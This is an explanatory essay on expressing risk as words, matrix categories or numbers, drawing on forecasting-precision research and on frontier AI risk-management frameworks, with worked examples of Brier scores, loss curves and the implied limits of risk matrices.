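Estimating a number takes more work than choosing a word, but it is worth doing if the number could change the decision. A number might have changed the decision in 1961, when President Kennedy asked the US military chiefs to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of overthrowing Castro's government at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's writer expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

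### What coarse categories cost

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then present the best direct test of what is lost by using vague categories. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

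The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A 60% forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and scored it again. For example, the US intelligence lexicon defines an even chance as 45 to 55%, so a forecast of 47% became 50%. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made the score 25% worse.

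Here is how much worse the scores became on average:

| Forecasters | US lexicon (seven levels) | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

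Sorting likelihoods into three categories, as a 3×3 matrix does, loses a lot of information. The US lexicon's seven categories lose much less, under 1% for most forecasters. That loss is statistically reliable but a fairly weak argument against a well-designed set of seven likelihood words.

The percentages for superforecasters exaggerate the loss of accuracy because their scores were so low to begin with. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.005, which is about fifty times as high but still excellent. Using three categories made superforecasters' scores 55% worse on the median question, rather than 236% worse.

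The method also assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its range. It counts "very unlikely" as 12.5%, but the median reader of the IPCC's sentences put the phrase at 33%. The study therefore measures the error from having few categories and leaves out the error from misreading them, which is probably larger for the US lexicon.

Friedman and colleagues also worked out how many categories each person could use before extra ones stopped making a reliable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 categories. One hour of training in probability added about two-thirds of a category, and working in a team added about half. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill, so a company can't easily justify vague ratings by saying that its assessors aren't good with numbers.

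### Rare and unprecedented events

Safety decisions often concern low probabilities, where the effect of rounding depends heavily on the forecaster's skill. Rounding forecasts of 0 to 14% to a single value made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters together, the average score became 3% worse, but the median score improved slightly. Many people's very low forecasts were probably too confident, and rounding made them less extreme.

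According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. This holds for the best forecasters. A very low estimate from someone with no record of accurate forecasts may be no better than a coarse category, so a company should test its assessors on questions with known answers before it relies on their estimate of 0.1%.

The study provides little evidence about the even smaller probabilities in safety limits. Its finest scale is whole percentages, and the Brier score hardly distinguishes between tiny chances. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, someone who forecasts 1 in a million understates the risk a thousandfold but scores only about 0.000001 worse on average than someone who forecasts 1 in 1,000.

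The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question needed a clear answer during the study. A question about whether an AI catastrophe will happen within twenty years meets neither condition. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to use words or numbers.

Some people doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on which similar events one compares it with. This reply works well for an election, which resembles many earlier elections. It helps less with the first superhuman AI system, which one expert might compare with earlier software and another with the arrival of a more capable species. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" has to make the same comparison, so using a word instead of a number doesn't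 avoid the problem.

More accurate estimates don't always lead to better decisions. In their study manuscript, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) note that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% often might not matter. It matters when the limit for acting lies between the two, which people can't always know in advance.

### Replacing the matrix

Krisper would avoid risk matrices altogether. In the alternative he describes, assessors give a range or a probability distribution for each input, such as how often an accident happens and how much it costs. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the loss each time. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The company compares this curve with the chances it is willing to tolerate. Here is an invented example:

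| Yearly loss above | Chance the company tolerates | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 7% |
| $10 million | 1% | 2% |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The company is within its limits at $1 million and $100 million but not at $10 million, so it might look for safeguards against medium-sized accidents. It wouldn't have known to do so from a single rating of "High".

Quantitative methods share some of the matrix's weaknesses. Krisper acknowledges that they can also leave out an important cause, that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right, and that the choice of which probabilities to tolerate is also arbitrary. His group was still gathering evidence for its own quantitative tool when he wrote.

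According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and they put the burden of proof on those who recommend them. This is fair, since the flaws of matrices are easy to demonstrate. But anyone who wants a company to spend more on quantitative analysis should also have to show that it improves the company's decisions.

### Keeping it with care

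Cox advised using risk matrices with caution. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that most of their flaws arise only when people use them in isolation. He would add a precise description of each risk, clear definitions of the categories, a separate comparison of costs and benefits, and an order of preference for safeguards, with eliminating the hazard first and protective equipment last.

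Talbot's example is a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from slipping on the water as "unlikely". They then find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years and would also bring scrutiny from an internal committee, so they raise the risk from "Very Low" to "Low". Talbot notes that a plumber would probably cost very little, so the company should presumably fix the pipe whatever the rating.

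Talbot also thinks that whether a risk ranks third or fourth on a list is unlikely to matter if both need attention. This is right when a company can deal with both. He expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if the risks and categories are well defined. That is probably too optimistic, because the analysts in Carvalho and Melo's study agreed poorly even when they had the same information.

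The information company Wolters Kluwer suggests spending less time deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical safeguards are reliable. This is good advice for hazards that clearly need safeguards, but someone still has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, which requires some kind of limit.

### Numbers where modelling is possible

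*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for AI, which experts from government, industry, academia and civil society discussed at a meeting organised by an Oxford research group. It recommends numeric estimates of likelihood and severity wherever modelling is possible. Where modelling isn't possible, the paper recommends defining risk tiers with scenarios. The top tier would be a harmful scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Tiers based only on a model's capabilities are the last resort.

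They consider cyberattacks well suited to numbers. Organisations already report incidents, which gives a baseline, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to well-protected ones, so analysts can use the early cases to correct their estimates. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may not be measurable numerically at all. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that even verbal categories capture discrimination poorly.

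This order of preference seems sensible, but Caputo and colleagues would stop using numbers when the error bars are "unacceptably large", and they don't say how large that is. A company could use this vagueness to avoid giving numbers for its most serious risks. Even a very wide range can be useful. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 1 in a million and 1 in 10, nobody can credibly claim that it is below 1 in 1,000.

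The meeting's report also recommends safety buffers, much like the EU Code's safety margin. The buffers should be larger when measurements are less accurate and when the tier is more severe.

### False precision

People usually object that numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by writing that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". An intelligence expert who wrote a leading textbook on the subject asked how a 7 in 10 chance differs from a 6 in 10 chance, beyond greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues partly answered this by finding that small differences between forecasts carried information across many forecasts, though nobody can show this for a single one.

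A range answers the objection better, because it shows uncertainty that a word hides. A probability distribution also shows which parts of the range are more plausible, and this can change the decision. If 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seem equally plausible, the overall probability is their average:

(0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.0037

That is about 1 in 270, nearly four times the middle value. Someone who reported only "about 1 in 1,000" would understate the risk.

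But people can trust a poorly supported number more than they should. An expert might guess 0.3% in a meeting, a colleague might copy the figure into a spreadsheet, and a year later a manager might use it to divide up a budget without knowing it was a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Matrix scores have this problem too, since a score of 12 looks at least as much like a measurement as "roughly 0.1 to 1%" does.

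There is less evidence about how precise numbers affect the people who use them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) noted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that people often defend vague estimates by arguing that precise ones could bias analysts or decision makers, but that researchers had rarely tested this rigorously. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the forecasting study, told the Holocaust Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that words and overly coarse scales made geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

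The best protection is to round the figure, give a range and write down its source. If the entry reads "0.1 to 1%, guessed by two engineers", the next reader can see how weak the estimate is and decide how much to rely on it.

### Mixed forms

Words and numbers can often be combined. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose describing a harmful scenario in words and setting a numeric limit on its probability. Their example allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In the long term, they would prefer to express severity in numbers too, but they consider this too difficult for now.

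The example shows that the words in such a limit need as much care as the number. "Damage" could mean a broken fence at a power station or a month without electricity. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If five developers each reached a separate 10% limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 41%. A clearer version would limit the combined chance, across all models, of an attack that cuts off power to 100,000 people for a day.

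Campos and colleagues then connect the limit to things a company can measure. If a model scores above a certain level on a test, its safeguards have to reach a matching level of effectiveness, or development stops. To design the test, a company could ask experts which hacking task, if a model could complete it, would raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. This ties a capability threshold to an estimated change in risk, which most company frameworks don't do. The connection is only as reliable as the experts' estimates, but outsiders can at least question them.

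Likelihood words with printed ranges are another mixed form. They suit reports whose reasoning is mostly in prose, provided each range is the estimate for that particular hazard, as in "unlikely (5 to 10% over two years)".

A matrix with numeric axes keeps the overview that people like while giving every category a measurable meaning. The EU Code accepts this format, and Caputo and colleagues recommend that each category correspond to a number. Numeric axes don't remove range compression, so hazards near the acceptance boundary still need their own estimates.

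### Finding the numeric limit in a matrix

A matrix with numeric axes implies a numeric limit even if nobody has stated one. To find it, multiply the highest probability by the highest severity in each accepted cell. The largest result is the most expected harm the matrix allows for a single hazard. Here is an invented matrix for financial losses, with that calculation in each accepted cell:

| Yearly probability | Up to $250,000 | $250,000–5 million | $5–20 million |
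|---|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | Accept: $50,000 | Reject | Reject |
| 1–5% | Accept: $12,500 | **Accept: $250,000** | Reject |
| Up to 1% | Accept: $2,500 | Accept: $50,000 | Accept: $200,000 |

The middle cell has the largest result:

0.05 × $5 million = $250,000 a year

The company therefore accepts hazards with an expected loss of up to $250,000 a year. If its managers thought they were tolerating at most $50,000, they would have to reject this cell and the one marked $200,000, or divide them into smaller cells.

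The matrix can also be strict. The smallest risk in a rejected cell is a 5% chance of losing $250,000, an expected loss of $12,500. The company would reject this risk but accept another with an expected loss twenty times as large.

The limit applies to each hazard separately, so forty accepted hazards could have a combined expected loss of up to $10 million a year. An open-ended severity category removes the limit. A company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of any loss above $20 million, the top category in JPT's example, would also accept a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year.

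For deaths, the highest accepted probability in each severity column is often more useful. With the Department of Defense's example probabilities, a programme that accepts Serious risks accepts "remote" fatal accidents, those with a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 over whatever period the ratings cover. If the rows have only words, the matrix has no numeric limit, and nobody should use it to accept a risk of death.

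### Steps for choosing

1. Check whether an estimate could change the decision. If the fix is cheap, as with the leaking pipe, make it and move on.
2. Describe the harm, who is exposed and the period clearly enough that two people would agree on whether the harm had happened.
3. Set the limit before anyone estimates the risk. If the public bears the risk, the company shouldn't set the limit alone. Caputo and colleagues would leave this decision to governments and public deliberation.
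4. Write down a rough probability range and the reasons for it.
5. If the whole range is on one side of the limit, report the result as a word or a matrix cell, with the range next to it. More precision wouldn't change the decision.
6. If the limit falls inside the range, collect data or model the steps that lead to the harm. If this doesn't settle the question, add safeguards until the top of the range is below the limit, or reject the risk.
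7. If nobody can defend even a wide range, choose a scenario or a capability that will trigger safeguards, and state openly that no probability lies behind it.
8. For a long list of hazards, sort them first in a matrix with numeric, logarithmic axes. Then make separate estimates for those that lie near the boundary or could kill many people, and add up the expected harm of everything accepted.
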